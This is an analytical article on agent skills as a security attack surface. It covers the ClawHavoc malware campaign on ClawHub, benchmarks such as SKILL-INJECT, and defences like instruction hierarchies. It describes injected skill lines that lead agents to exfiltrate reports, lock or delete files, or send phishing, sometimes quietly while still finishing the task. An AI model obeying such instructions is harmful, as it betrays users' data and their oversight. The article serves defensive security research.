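# Agent skills as an attack surface: why instructions in plain language escape endpoint and application security controls

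## What an agent skill is and how an agent loads it

An agent skill is a folder of plain-language instructions that an AI agent opens and follows when a task calls for them. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents, but only the instruction file is required. A skill might explain how to fill in a PDF form or build a spreadsheet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products, many of them from its competitors, now support it. Because these instructions direct software that can run commands on a person's computer, security researchers also study skills as an attack surface, a route an outsider might use to get in.

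Here, an agent is a large language model that plans steps and acts through tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file system and a network connection. The model only produces text. A conventional program, often called the harness, picks out the commands in that text, runs them and returns the results to the model, which then writes its next step. The information available to the model when it decides on that step is called its context window. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the harness places first), the user's messages, the contents of any files the agent has opened, and the output of earlier commands. The window has a limited length, which explains much of how skills work.

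Any text in the context window can affect what the model does next. Prompt injection exploits this by using text to make a model follow instructions its user did not authorise. The injection is direct if an attacker writes it into the skill, and indirect if the skill fetches it from somewhere else, such as a web page. In March 2026, Red Hat, an enterprise software company, compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers have a dependable remedy for SQL injection, but Red Hat found none for language models, because nothing in a prompt reliably separates data from instructions.

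Organisations defend against malicious software with two kinds of controls. Endpoint controls are security tools on the user's machine, including antivirus, allowlists of approved applications, data-loss prevention, and endpoint detection and response (EDR), which records processes, file access and connections and flags suspicious patterns. Application controls check software before or while it runs, using methods such as code review, static analysis, malware scanning and signing, all of which Red Hat suggests for skills.

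### A skill for filling in PDF forms

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains the format through one of the company's own skills. Claude could already make sense of a PDF but had little ability to change one, for instance by filling in a form. The skill that supplies this ability is a folder with a main file, SKILL.md, two further text files called reference.md and forms.md, and a Python script that reads a PDF and extracts all its form fields. A much shortened SKILL.md for such a folder could look like this:

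```
---
name: pdf
description: Reads PDF files and fills in forms. Use when the user mentions a PDF.
---
To answer a question about a PDF, extract its text first.
To fill in a form, read forms.md and follow the steps there.
```

The lines between the dashes are the header. The Agent Skills *Specification*, which defines the format, requires the header to include a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Authors can also add a licence, a note on the environment the skill needs, their own metadata, and an experimental list of pre-approved tools that only some agents support.

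The body follows the header, and the specification sets "no format restrictions" on it. The specification recommends step-by-step instructions, sample inputs and outputs, and common edge cases, but an author may write anything that helps the agent do the job. The project's validation tool checks the header against the rules above, but it has no rules to check for the body.

A few ordinary sentences in a skill's body can authorize many kinds of action. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a representative PDF skill whose body instructs the agent to run a bundled extraction script, allows it to read any PDF in the current folder and write results to an output folder, and instructs it to download PDFs from the network before processing them. Each of these is reasonable for a PDF tool, but the header mentions only extracting text and tables from PDFs.

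Anthropic's working version is much larger than either example. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps dated notes on skills on his blog, asked Claude for a copy of its skills folder and received one. This was in October 2025, a few days before the official announcement. The folder held skills for Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDF files, with dozens of ready-made Python scripts. One script finds the form fields in a PDF, fills them with the values it receives and saves the finished document.

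### Three stages of loading

If an agent has many skills, loading all of them in full would take up too much of its context window, so the format has the agent load each skill in stages. Anthropic calls this design progressive disclosure.

At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, normally into the system prompt. According to the specification, these take up roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and the body should be kept under 5,000. Twenty skills take up about 2,000 tokens at the start of a session, whereas loading their bodies as well would add up to 100,000 if each were at the recommended maximum.

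Suppose the user now asks the agent to fill in a tax form that came as a PDF. The context window holds the system prompt, the list of skills and the request. The model picks the PDF skill from the list as relevant and issues a command to read SKILL.md. In this second stage, the full text of the file enters the context window. SKILL.md points to forms.md for filling in forms, so in the third stage the model opens that file too, then proceeds with the task. It has no reason to open reference.md unless the task requires it. If the user had only wanted a summary of the document, the model would not have opened forms.md either.

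Li and colleagues write the second stage as a function $r(q, m_i)$, where $q$ is a request and $m_i$ is the metadata (name and description) of skill $i$. The value is 1 if the skill applies and 0 if it does not, and the agent loads the skill's body only when the value is 1. No fixed rule computes $r$; the model decides by comparing the description's meaning with the request. It has not yet seen the body, so it relies on the skill author's own summary, and Li and colleagues point out that no mechanism checks that the body matches that summary.

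The model uses scripts differently from text files. It issues a command to run the script, the computer executes it, and the output enters the context window. In the PDF example, the output is a list of form fields, which Anthropic notes Claude can obtain without loading either the script or the PDF into context. Anthropic's engineering reasons for this are sensible. A program needs far less computation than a language model for jobs such as sorting a list, and it does them the same way every time.

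This efficiency also creates a blind spot, because the agent may see only the script's output, which need not reflect everything the script did. If a script returned a correct list of fields but also sent the PDF to a stranger's server, the context window would contain the same list as if the script had only returned the fields.

An agent that can read files can open a script like any other text, so Li and colleagues go too far when they state that a script's source code never enters the context. Anthropic advises skill authors to make clear whether Claude should run a script or read it as reference. In its instructions for the coding agent Codex, which Willison reproduced in December 2025, OpenAI asks the model to prefer "running or patching" bundled scripts over retyping long stretches of code, and a model can hardly patch a script without reading it. But when a script appears to work,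 the format gives the agent no reason to read the source, and reading it uses tokens.

### What the model decides and what ordinary software decides

Much of this process is conventional programming. The developer guide from Agent Skills, the project that publishes the specification, describes what the harness does before the model is involved. The harness searches certain folders, usually one set belonging to the current project and one belonging to the user, for subfolders that contain a file named exactly SKILL.md. It reads each file's header, and if two skills share a name, the project's skill takes precedence over the user's. It drops any skill that the user has switched off or that a permission setting forbids, and compiles the rest into a catalogue. The catalogue goes into the system prompt or, in some products, into the description of a tool for loading skills.

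The guide advises developers to load a skill with a warning if its name breaks the rules, and to skip it only if the description is missing or the header is unreadable. Its advice is more cautious for skills in a project folder, which it suggests loading only once the user has marked the folder as trusted. These skills come with the project, so a person who downloads a stranger's code may also get the stranger's skills.

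The model decides which skills are relevant. A developer could have the harness match keywords instead, but according to the guide, most products rely on the model's judgement. Users can also bypass that judgement by naming a skill in a command. The harness then finds the file and inserts the text itself.

Once the body is in the context window, the model also decides which steps apply to the request, what order to take them in, which extra files to open, and which scripts to run and on what inputs. No component translates the body into a fixed procedure beforehand, so the same SKILL.md can lead to different actions on different requests. Li and colleagues observe that someone who inspects a skill's contents cannot foresee every behaviour they will produce.

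When the model requests an action, ordinary software takes over again. The harness may run the command immediately, prompt the user for approval or refuse. Microsoft requires developers who use its agent framework to supply a script runner before an agent can execute script files from a skill folder. Without one, the agent can read the skill but cannot run its code. A script runs with the agent's permissions, which Red Hat notes are often the same as the user's. The access this gives the script depends on the product. Li and colleagues describe a single SKILL.md that runs inside an isolated environment on Anthropic's cloud service but with the full privileges of the local machine in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code has since gained optional isolation modes.

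The harness also determines how long the instructions stay in the context window. In a long session, it may shorten or delete older messages to free up space. The developers' guide recommends exempting skill text, because an agent that lost its instructions halfway through would keep working, but less well and with no visible error. In a harness that follows this advice, a skill body loaded for one request is still in the context window during the next.

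### Origin and adoption

Anthropic announced skills on 16 October 2025 as a feature of its own products and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny", readable in a few minutes, and "heavily under-specified". Both qualities made it easy to adopt. A product that can already browse folders and read files needs little else to support skills, and OpenAI had quietly added them to ChatGPT and Codex by mid-December, before the standard was published. In February 2026, OpenAI added support to its API for developers.

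Agent Skills' *Client Showcase*, the project's official list of compatible products, had 33 entries in April 2026. Most were tools for programmers, including Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe. The list also included the data platforms Databricks and Snowflake, and Agentman, which automates healthcare billing. The format had therefore already spread to systems that handle business and medical records.

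Anthropic no longer owns the Agent Skills standard alone. On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a body under the Linux Foundation, announced that the company had contributed the standard to it. Li and colleagues already describe the foundation as the steward and mention the transfer alongside the December 2025 release, but the foundation's own announcement establishes the October date. Deutscher (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, reports that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba donated projects on the same day, bringing the foundation's total to ten.

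The specification covers what goes inside a skill folder but not where the folder should be stored. Developers have largely settled this by convention, and many agents now search a shared folder, .agents/skills, in addition to their own. A skill that someone installs there for one agent automatically appears in the catalogue of every other agent on the machine that follows the convention.

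## Why skills written in plain language suit both builders and attackers

A skill takes little work to write. The agent already has most of the tools it needs, so the author only has to explain how to use them for the task. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) compares an agent without skills to a mathematical genius working out a tax return from first principles. Most people would rather hire someone who has filed thousands of returns, and a skill gives the agent some of that experience in written form.

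Anthropic kept the format simple on purpose. A team can track changes to a folder of text files in Git, store it in Google Drive and share it like any other folder. According to the company, product managers, analysts and others outside engineering already write skills, and they can create and test their first one in under 30 minutes with a guided tool. That estimate presumably applies to simple skills such as a status report writer, which takes about 100 lines, whereas a skill for analysing RNA sequencing data can exceed 2,500. The company also wants skills to work on any AI platform, so that an author can reach the users of many products with a single skill.

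These conveniences help attackers too. Someone who wants to misuse a stranger's agent doesn't have to find a flaw in its software, because the agent already has useful access and follows written instructions. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a 2026 scheme that relied on this. The operator needed a website and a wallet, and a skill called letssendit directed agents to pay cryptocurrency into that wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator could buy a new token at its lowest price before allocating any to them. When the token went on public sale, outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.

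### From plugins to skills

Li and colleagues compare skills with two earlier ways of extending language models. The first was ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024 to give the model access to live information and outside services. A plugin's developer wrote a manifest, a file that listed every operation the plugin offered and the type of value each one accepted. A flight-search plugin, for example, might accept two airport codes and a date. ChatGPT filled in the values and sent the request to the developer's server, so the plugin's code ran there and not on the user's machine. ChatGPT could request only the operations listed in the manifest. Every plugin also had to pass automated and human checks before it could appear in the plugin store.

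These limits made plugins safer but also harder to build and less useful. Developers had to know how to program, and they could offer remote operations but not long procedures that involved decisions. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Li and colleagues use plugins as the benchmark for security and rate their separation between data and instructions as secure by design. That rating is somewhat generous, because a plugin's reply still entered the context window as text, where it could influence the model.

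The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools. Connecting ten applications to fifty tools could otherwise take up to 500 separate connectors, but with MCP each application and each tool implements the protocol only once. An MCP server, the program that provides the tools, still describes each one with typed parameters. But the server can run on the user's machine with the user's access, and its developer can distribute it without central review. Users gained a much wider choice of tools, including ones that work on local files, but lost the checks that plugins had to pass.

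Skills removed the need to program at all. Because authors write free text instead of defining typed operations, they can describe a whole procedure, a company's rules or an expert's rules of thumb. Skills can also build on MCP. Anthropic's example is a competitor-analysis skill that combines web search, internal databases reached through MCP, Slack messages and Notion pages. Security software can check a typed request against a list of permitted operations, but free text comes with no such list.

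| | ChatGPT plugins | Model Context Protocol | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author writes | A typed list of operations and the server behind it | A server program with typed tools | Free text, with optional scripts |
| Authoring effort | High | Medium | Low |
| Security review before publication | Mandatory, automated and human | None required | None required by the format; registries differ |
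| Where the code runs | The developer's server | The user's machine or a remote server | Wherever the agent runs, often the user's machine |

Li and colleagues report that the major community registries publish skills without a mandatory security review. This was true of ClawHub, one of the largest, at the start of 2026, but it has since introduced automated checks. Skill authors can also publish without a community registry. GitHub's *gh skill publish* describes a command that releases skills directly from a code repository. The checks it lists, like those in the format's own validation tool, cover the header but not the instructions.

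### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw became popular very quickly in early 2026, under the successive names Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw. Its users commonly connect it to their email, calendars and messaging accounts, and let it run commands and edit files. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. Li and colleagues point out that an attempt therefore required only the attacker's time to prepare the package.

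*ClawHavoc*, a report by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. The skill posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a prediction market. Three more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account, hightower6eu.

Koi Security, a security company, disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had used his own OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and he validated each finding. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists the disguises, which include 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills with names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool. Many of the names differed only by a random suffix. Because ClawHub had no fee and no reviewer, attackers could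 post nearly the same skill dozens of times and lose nothing if users ignored most of the copies.

A typical victim might have wanted a skill for summarising YouTube videos. The skill came with professional-looking documentation, which Antiy CERT puts at 500 to 700 lines and suspects the attackers generated with AI. Under a heading such as "Prerequisites", the attackers claimed that the skill needed a separate helper program. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which automated scanners could not inspect. The archive contained a trojan that could record keystrokes and steal credentials. Mac users got a command to paste into their terminal, which downloaded a program called Atomic Stealer.

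Atomic Stealer is an infostealer, malware that collects passwords and other valuable data and sends them to its operator. Criminals can rent it on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi Security. It takes passwords saved in browsers and the Mac's keychain, the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram chats, and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers. The Hacker News (2026) described all 335 skills in the campaign as ways to install Atomic Stealer, but that description omits the campaign's separate Windows trojan.

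Both the malware and the trick were already known. When Antiy CERT examined a Mac sample, 26 of the 65 antivirus engines on the file-scanning service VirusTotal already flagged it. Antiy CERT calls the fake prerequisite a variant of ClickFix, a technique that spread widely from 2024 and persuades people to run a harmful command themselves, often as a supposed fix for a computer problem. It argues that technically skilled users were especially vulnerable because they are used to installing extra components to get AI tools working, so another such request would not have seemed suspicious.

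### Persuading the person as well as the agent

Published accounts differ on whether the fake prerequisites targeted the user or the agent. Koi Security describes a user who follows the instructions, and Antiy CERT states that the attackers relied on deceiving people and avoided triggering downloads through OpenClaw. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* instead describes skills that told the agent to download and run outside programs, and Unit 42 describes the early campaigns similarly.

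The same paragraph can work on either an agent or its user. An agent with shell access might run the command itself. A more cautious agent might pass the request on to its user, who could take it as the agent's own advice. Even when an agent ran the Mac command, the attackers still had reason to involve a person, because Atomic Stealer opened a fake dialogue box asking for the system password to gain wider access.

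Of the 341 malicious skills in Koi Security's breakdown, 338 relied on persuading a person or an agent to install a program from outside the skill. These were the 335 skills in the main campaign and three others that promoted a fake authentication tool in a similar way. The remaining three carried malicious code in their own scripts, so a person only had to install the skill and use it normally. Two were Polymarket tools whose search function worked as advertised but also gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The third, a weather skill called rankaj, sent out OpenClaw's configuration file, which can hold the keys to a user's paid AI services.

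ClawHavoc is therefore weaker evidence of a new kind of attack than its size suggests. Koi Security compares it with earlier campaigns that used software packages and browser extensions, where attackers also imitated popular names and exploited permissive publishing rules. A misleading installation guide could accompany a package or extension too, but an agent may also read a skill's guide and act on it.

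### Reconciling the counts

Koi Security originally found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 12% of the 2,857 there. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and the company's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, or just under 8%. The newly found skills included PDF tools, coding agents and fake security scanners.

Antiy CERT reported a higher figure, 1,184, on 5 February. It counted all the malicious packages it could find in ClawHub's historical repository, including skills that the registry had already taken down, and attributed them to twelve accounts. Hightower6eu had published 677 of them and another account 390, together about 90%. The total also includes skills that Koi Security treated as separate from the main campaign, such as rankaj. Li and colleagues attribute all 1,184 to ClawHavoc, but 335 is the better figure for the campaign as Koi Security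 first defined it.

The same difference in method probably explains most of the gap between Antiy CERT's and VirusTotal's counts for hightower6eu. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. Gooding's *OpenClaw Skill Marketplace Emerges as Active Malware Vector* (2026) reported that VirusTotal had analysed 3,016 skills and traced 314 malicious ones to one publisher, which The Decoder identifies as hightower6eu.

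The research audit *ClawdPwned* reported a far lower number. It checked 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language models and judged 49 likely to be malicious. Some of the 49 came from accounts on Antiy CERT's list, but the audit also flagged a shopping skill from another publisher that collected full credit card details. The sample may have missed most of the mass upload of 31 January, either because the researchers collected it earlier or because ClawHub had already begun removing skills. A count from a few days in one registry's history is a poor guide to how common malicious skills are in general, which larger studies have tried to measure.

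### What is known about victims

Neither Koi Security nor Antiy CERT published a count of infected computers. The nearest figure is Antiy CERT's download count for 60 malicious packages from one account that were still available on 5 February. They had been downloaded 14,285 times in total, or about 240 times each.

This figure could be higher or lower than the number of victims. A download infected a computer only if a person or an agent also followed the fake prerequisites. Attackers also had an incentive to inflate the count, and Li and colleagues cite a report that they did so during ClawHavoc and got one malicious skill to the top of its category. Security companies auditing the registry may have added some downloads too. But the 60 packages were only about 5% of those identified by Antiy CERT, which gave no download total for the rest.

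The attackers distributed tools for stealing credentials at ecosystem scale, but how many people lost passwords or money is unknown. Li and colleagues therefore go further than this evidence allows when they summarise the campaign's impact as "credential theft at ecosystem scale".

### How ClawHub responded

The project's first response was largely manual. By 3 February its maintainers had removed the skills they knew about and published a security advisory. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills, and any skill reported by three different people was hidden automatically. Antiy CERT considered these steps necessary but far from sufficient. It recommended automated analysis and a dedicated response team, like those of large app stores.

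ClawHub soon added automated scanning through a partnership with VirusTotal. It packages each published skill and uses a digital fingerprint to check whether VirusTotal has already analysed it. If not, ClawHub uploads the whole package. A language model then examines SKILL.md and the accompanying files and summarises what they would do, including any instructions that might push an agent into unsafe behaviour. In the version announced at launch, ClawHub approved skills with a benign result, attached a warning to suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that this was "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions in ordinary language would not match a virus signature.

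Unit 42 found that the original trick could still get through. On 17 May 2026, an account published two skills for users of TradingView, a financial charting service. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite that Koi Security had described in February, but with a different infostealer and delivery server. ClawHub's automated audit passed one skill and returned no verdict on the other. Unit 42 reported these and three more malicious skills, and OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. Unit 42's parent company has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells protection against malicious skills, including a product from Koi. The five missed skills still show that the scanning had gaps, though not how often it failed.

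ClawHub has tightened its rules since then. On 1 June it announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA would help screen skills. OpenClaw's *Publishing* now states that a new release stays hidden until it passes automated security checks, and that ClawHub will not publish it if the checks find malicious content, repeatedly fail or time out. Publishers also can't label their own skills "official", "verified" or "trusted". OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that an audit mainly checks whether a skill's content and the access it requests match what users would expect from its name and description, and warns that a pass does not guarantee safety.

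An attacker now has to get a skill past an automated audit and may have to wait longer before trying. A publisher's GitHub account must be at least 14 days old, according to the unofficial guide *ClawHub*. But OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* still describes the registry as "open to publishing", and attackers can also use other registries, as they did in a July 2026 campaign on skills.sh.

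## How instructions in a skill can override the user's goal

A goal override occurs when a malicious skill's text leads the agent to pursue an attacker's aim instead of the user's or alongside it. An override is harder to notice when the agent pursues both aims, because it still delivers the work the user asked for.

### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to update the sales figures in a quarterly PowerPoint report. The agent has a presentation skill from a public registry. Most of the skill is sound advice about layout and colour, but its author has added an instruction to send a copy of the report to the backup address after any change.

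The model picks the presentation skill by comparing the user's request with the description written by the skill's author. Li and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that the author controls both inputs, because the request comes from the user. But an author can write a description that fits a great many requests. In a large collection, the model also has to choose the skill over similar ones. *Surviving the Router* (2026) tests malicious skills under that condition, using 75 prompts and a pool of about 80,000 skills. Most other experiments start with the malicious skill already installed.

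The body of SKILL.md then enters the context window. The model has good reason to follow it, because a skill exists to supply procedures the model would otherwise lack. The harness may reinforce this. *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025), a developer's blog post, reproduces messages captured from a Claude Code session, including a note to the model that a skill, once invoked, will "provide detailed instructions on how to complete the task".

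The model now opens the file, changes the figures and saves it. The backup line is the next applicable step, so the model requests an upload. If the harness allows the upload, the model then sends the user a message that the report is ready, which might not mention the backup.

The user asked for new figures and gave no instruction about backups, so the agent never had to choose between the user and the skill's author.

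### Why wording does not reveal intent

The same backup line could be legitimate or harmful, depending on who runs the address. Many companies want automatic copies of their documents, so if the company's IT department runs the address, the agent has done what the company wants. If the skill's author runs it, the agent has given a stranger the company's sales figures.

The two cases differ in facts that the sentence doesn't contain, such as who controls the address and whether the company approved it. Even knowing who owns the address may not be enough, because a company could allow backups of its sales reports there but forbid them for documents about an unannounced merger.

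Much of the benchmark in *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions that are acceptable in some settings and harmful in others, including a line about backups in a presentation skill. The paper draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. In another example, an agent shares a summary with the team through a collaboration tool, which is routine for internal documentation but a leak if the agent has been working with passwords.

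An agent could try to establish the missing facts by checking its system prompt for a list of approved addresses or by asking the user. These steps may not help, because many deployments have no such list and many users wouldn't recognise the address. The agent could also refuse every upload to an unfamiliar server, but it would then fail at legitimate skills that depend on outside services.

### A file made entirely of instructions

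Programmers prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, with parameterised queries. For example, the programmer of a library's search page writes a fixed query that finds every title by a given author, with a placeholder for the author's name. The program sends the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text never becomes part of the query. If a visitor types a database command into the search box, the database looks for an author with that name and finds none.

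The harness labels each part of a language model's context window by source, and developers train models to take account of the labels, but the model still receives everything as one sequence of text. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent that uses skills has no basis for refusing to treat retrieved text as an instruction.

The comparison with databases is imperfect, though, because parameterised queries protect against a malicious value but not against an attacker who writes the query itself. Whoever writes a malicious skill is in that attacker's position. A perfect boundary between instructions and data would therefore do little against direct injection, because the harmful line in SKILL.md is an instruction among other instructions, in the file where the agent is meant to find them. It would help a great deal against indirect injection, where an honest skill has the agent open a web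 page containing an attacker's hidden instructions, because the agent could treat the page purely as data. Some skills blur this distinction by sending the agent to an outside page for its instructions, which the page's owner can later rewrite.

Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, raised this problem in the same month that Anthropic introduced skills. Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions hidden in data. The researchers argued that such defences cannot work on skills by definition, because a skill consists entirely of instructions. An attacker who hides text in an email may have to refine it many times before a model obeys it, but a model normally treats every line of a skill as an instruction to follow. The researchers also noted that non-technical users would install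 skills, that coding agents often have access to private information, and that skill files can be too long for people to check properly. According to Li and colleagues, three lines of text were enough to redirect an agent.

The *SKILL-INJECT* paper, which shares three authors with the earlier one, covers the standard defences in more detail. One approach, spotlighting, puts markers around outside text. Another trains a model to ignore any instruction in the part of its input reserved for data. Stricter designs fix the agent's plan from trusted sources, such as the user's request, before it reads anything else. All of these defences rely on the agent being able to take its instructions from the user and treat everything else as data. Skills break this separation because users install them so that the agent will follow someone else's instructions.

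In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), models resisted hand-written injections in all 140 browser trials, but skill files written for the study got Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to carry out harmful instructions at high rates in coding tasks. The tasks and the wording of the attacks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the skill format. The paper does not claim that comparable skills exist in public registries.

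### How SKILL-INJECT measured the problem

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Snyk, a security company with its own skill scanner, published *SKILL-INJECT* in February 2026. They started with 23 skills for work such as document editing, machine learning, payments and healthcare. They inserted 30 obvious injections, which an agent should never follow, and 41 contextual ones, which could be legitimate in the right setting. They then paired the injections with realistic user tasks to produce 202 test cases, 76 obvious and 126 contextual.

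One of the obvious injections, in a skill for Python programming, has the agent carry out a ransomware attack. It is the seventh item in a list of good working practices and, under the pretext of data security, calls for locking the user's documents, sending the passwords to an outside server and deleting the originals. Other obvious injections involve wiping the user's files or sending phishing messages to all of the user's contacts.

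Each test ran in an isolated container with a log of every command. A different language model then examined the agent's output, the files and the command log, and judged separately whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the attacker's.

The researchers ran the contextual injections under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no special guidance. In the second, a policy in the system prompt (or, for OpenAI's Codex, in a standing instruction file) prohibited the type of action the injection called for. In the third, a policy explicitly approved that type of action, so an agent that carried out the instruction was behaving correctly. The table below shows how often each of eight of the models followed the injected instruction.

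| Model | Obvious injections | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, prohibited | Contextual, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
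| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which don't always match its running text. For contextual injections without a policy, for example, the text gives a range of 41% to 79%, while the detailed results range from 8.6% to 67.6%. The abstract mentions success rates of up to 80%. The lower figures in the detailed results are still high for a test in which one added instruction could make the user lose their files.

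Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini followed the obvious injections more often than the ambiguous ones. The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap may mean little, but both models sometimes followed instructions that any person would recognise as destructive.

Prohibiting the action lowered the rate for every model in the table, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 30.2% to 6.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model the researchers also tested, the rate rose slightly, from 37.4% to 41.0%.

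The warnings may have been weaker than necessary. In the published backup example, the policy prohibits transfers to "unapproved destinations" but doesn't name the address in the skill, so the agent has to infer that the address is unapproved. The policy also opens with a statement that some of the actions below may seem ambiguous but are necessary. That statement was written to introduce both approvals and prohibitions, and it could easily confuse a model when a prohibition follows. A company that listed its approved addresses might do better than these results suggest.

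### More control for the attacker

In the basic version of the test, the attacker could only add text to the body of SKILL.md. In another version, the attacker could also add a script to the skill folder and refer to it in the instructions. Across the models in this comparison, the attack success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual injections and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. In many cases the model ran the script without opening it, so it could not detect and refuse the harmful part.

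Position in the file mattered as well. The researchers placed each obvious injection at five points in a skill and counted the attack as successful if the agent followed the injection at least once. By that measure, 66.7% of injections succeeded against Sonnet 4.5, compared with 46.3% in single runs, and 38.9% succeeded against GPT-5.2, compared with 18.3%. The two measures used different sets of injections and different judges, so the size of the increase is approximate. Changing the user's task while leaving the skill unchanged made no statistically significant difference.

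Single-run success rates understate what a real attacker could achieve, because an attacker who publishes a skill gets a new attempt every time a user's agent loads it. The attacker can also publish several versions at once, as the ClawHavoc attackers did with hundreds of near-identical skills.

### What a low success rate can hide

An attack can fail because the agent recognised it, or because the agent never got to the malicious instructions. *SKILL-INJECT* also tested GPT-4, which had the lowest attack success rate and the lowest task completion rate. It completed so few tasks largely because many of the skill files were too long for its context window, so it missed the attacker's instructions along with the legitimate ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model in the table, completed only 64.8% of user tasks when it had no policy to follow, so it may also have avoided some attacks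 because it never reached the relevant steps.

A model can be hard to mislead and still be useful, though. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were among the harder models to mislead, and each completed 96.1% of user tasks in the same condition.

Later researchers have tried to separate these explanations. *SkillJect* (Jia et al., 2026) distinguishes agents that explicitly refuse a malicious instruction from agents that carry out the rest of the skill without following it. *SkillHarm* (2026), a benchmark of 879 attack samples, reports a refusal rate, an overall attack success rate, and a success rate for only the runs in which the agent engaged with the harmful file. This last measure excludes runs in which the agent happened not to open the file, so the agent gets no credit for caution in those runs.

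### Newer models and stronger attacks

Published results for 2026 models are harder to interpret because researchers usually changed the attack at the same time as the model. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Jia and colleagues' automated method succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 34% to 57% of cases, using 100 skills from ClawHub and four types of injection. Another method, POISE, inserted a single plausible instruction into an existing procedure, and an attack counted as successful only if the user's task also passed its checks. With GPT-5.2 running in Codex, POISE had an 89% success rate on 25 tasks from *SKILL-INJECT*.

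GPT-5.2 looked fairly robust in the original benchmark, where it followed 30.2% of the contextual injections and 18.3% of the obvious ones. The POISE result suggests that it resisted those attacks in large part because they were simple, although POISE used a smaller set of tasks and only three types of harm. But the same method had only a 16% success rate on 27 tasks from SkillsBench, a different collection of skills, so results on one benchmark are evidently a poor guide to results on another.

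*One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap. On *SKILL-INJECT* tasks, its attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against both Codex and a configuration using DeepSeek Pro. The rates were 77.9% for Claude Code and 62.6% for Antigravity, Google's coding agent. On SkillsBench, the highest rate for any of the four was 60.9%. The injections changed the agents' completion rate on *SKILL-INJECT* tasks by less than four percentage points, so a user who judged an agent by its finished work would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

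The most recent of these results come from *SkillPoison* (2026), which studies a different kind of attack. It targets agents that write their own skills from past experience, and works by corrupting that experience. Against one such system using Qwen V3.8 Flash, the attack succeeded in 84% of cases on a language-understanding test and 51.2% on a programming test. The paper reports comparable results with GPT-5.5. Newer models can therefore still be manipulated through skills, but none of these figures shows whether they have become better or worse at resisting the attacks that *SKILL-INJECT* used in February.

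### Ranking instructions by source

Developers' main answer to conflicting instructions is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by where it came from. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines a typical order:

$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool}$$

The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the earlier conversation and finally the output of tools, such as the contents of a file. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

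The paper adds that whether a piece of text is an instruction or data depends on context. In its example, the system prompt prohibits sharing project details outside the organisation, and one of the user's emails asks for such details. If the user wants a summary of the emails, the request is data to report. In another context, the same email can be an instruction to send the details, which the model should refuse because the system prompt's rule ranks higher.

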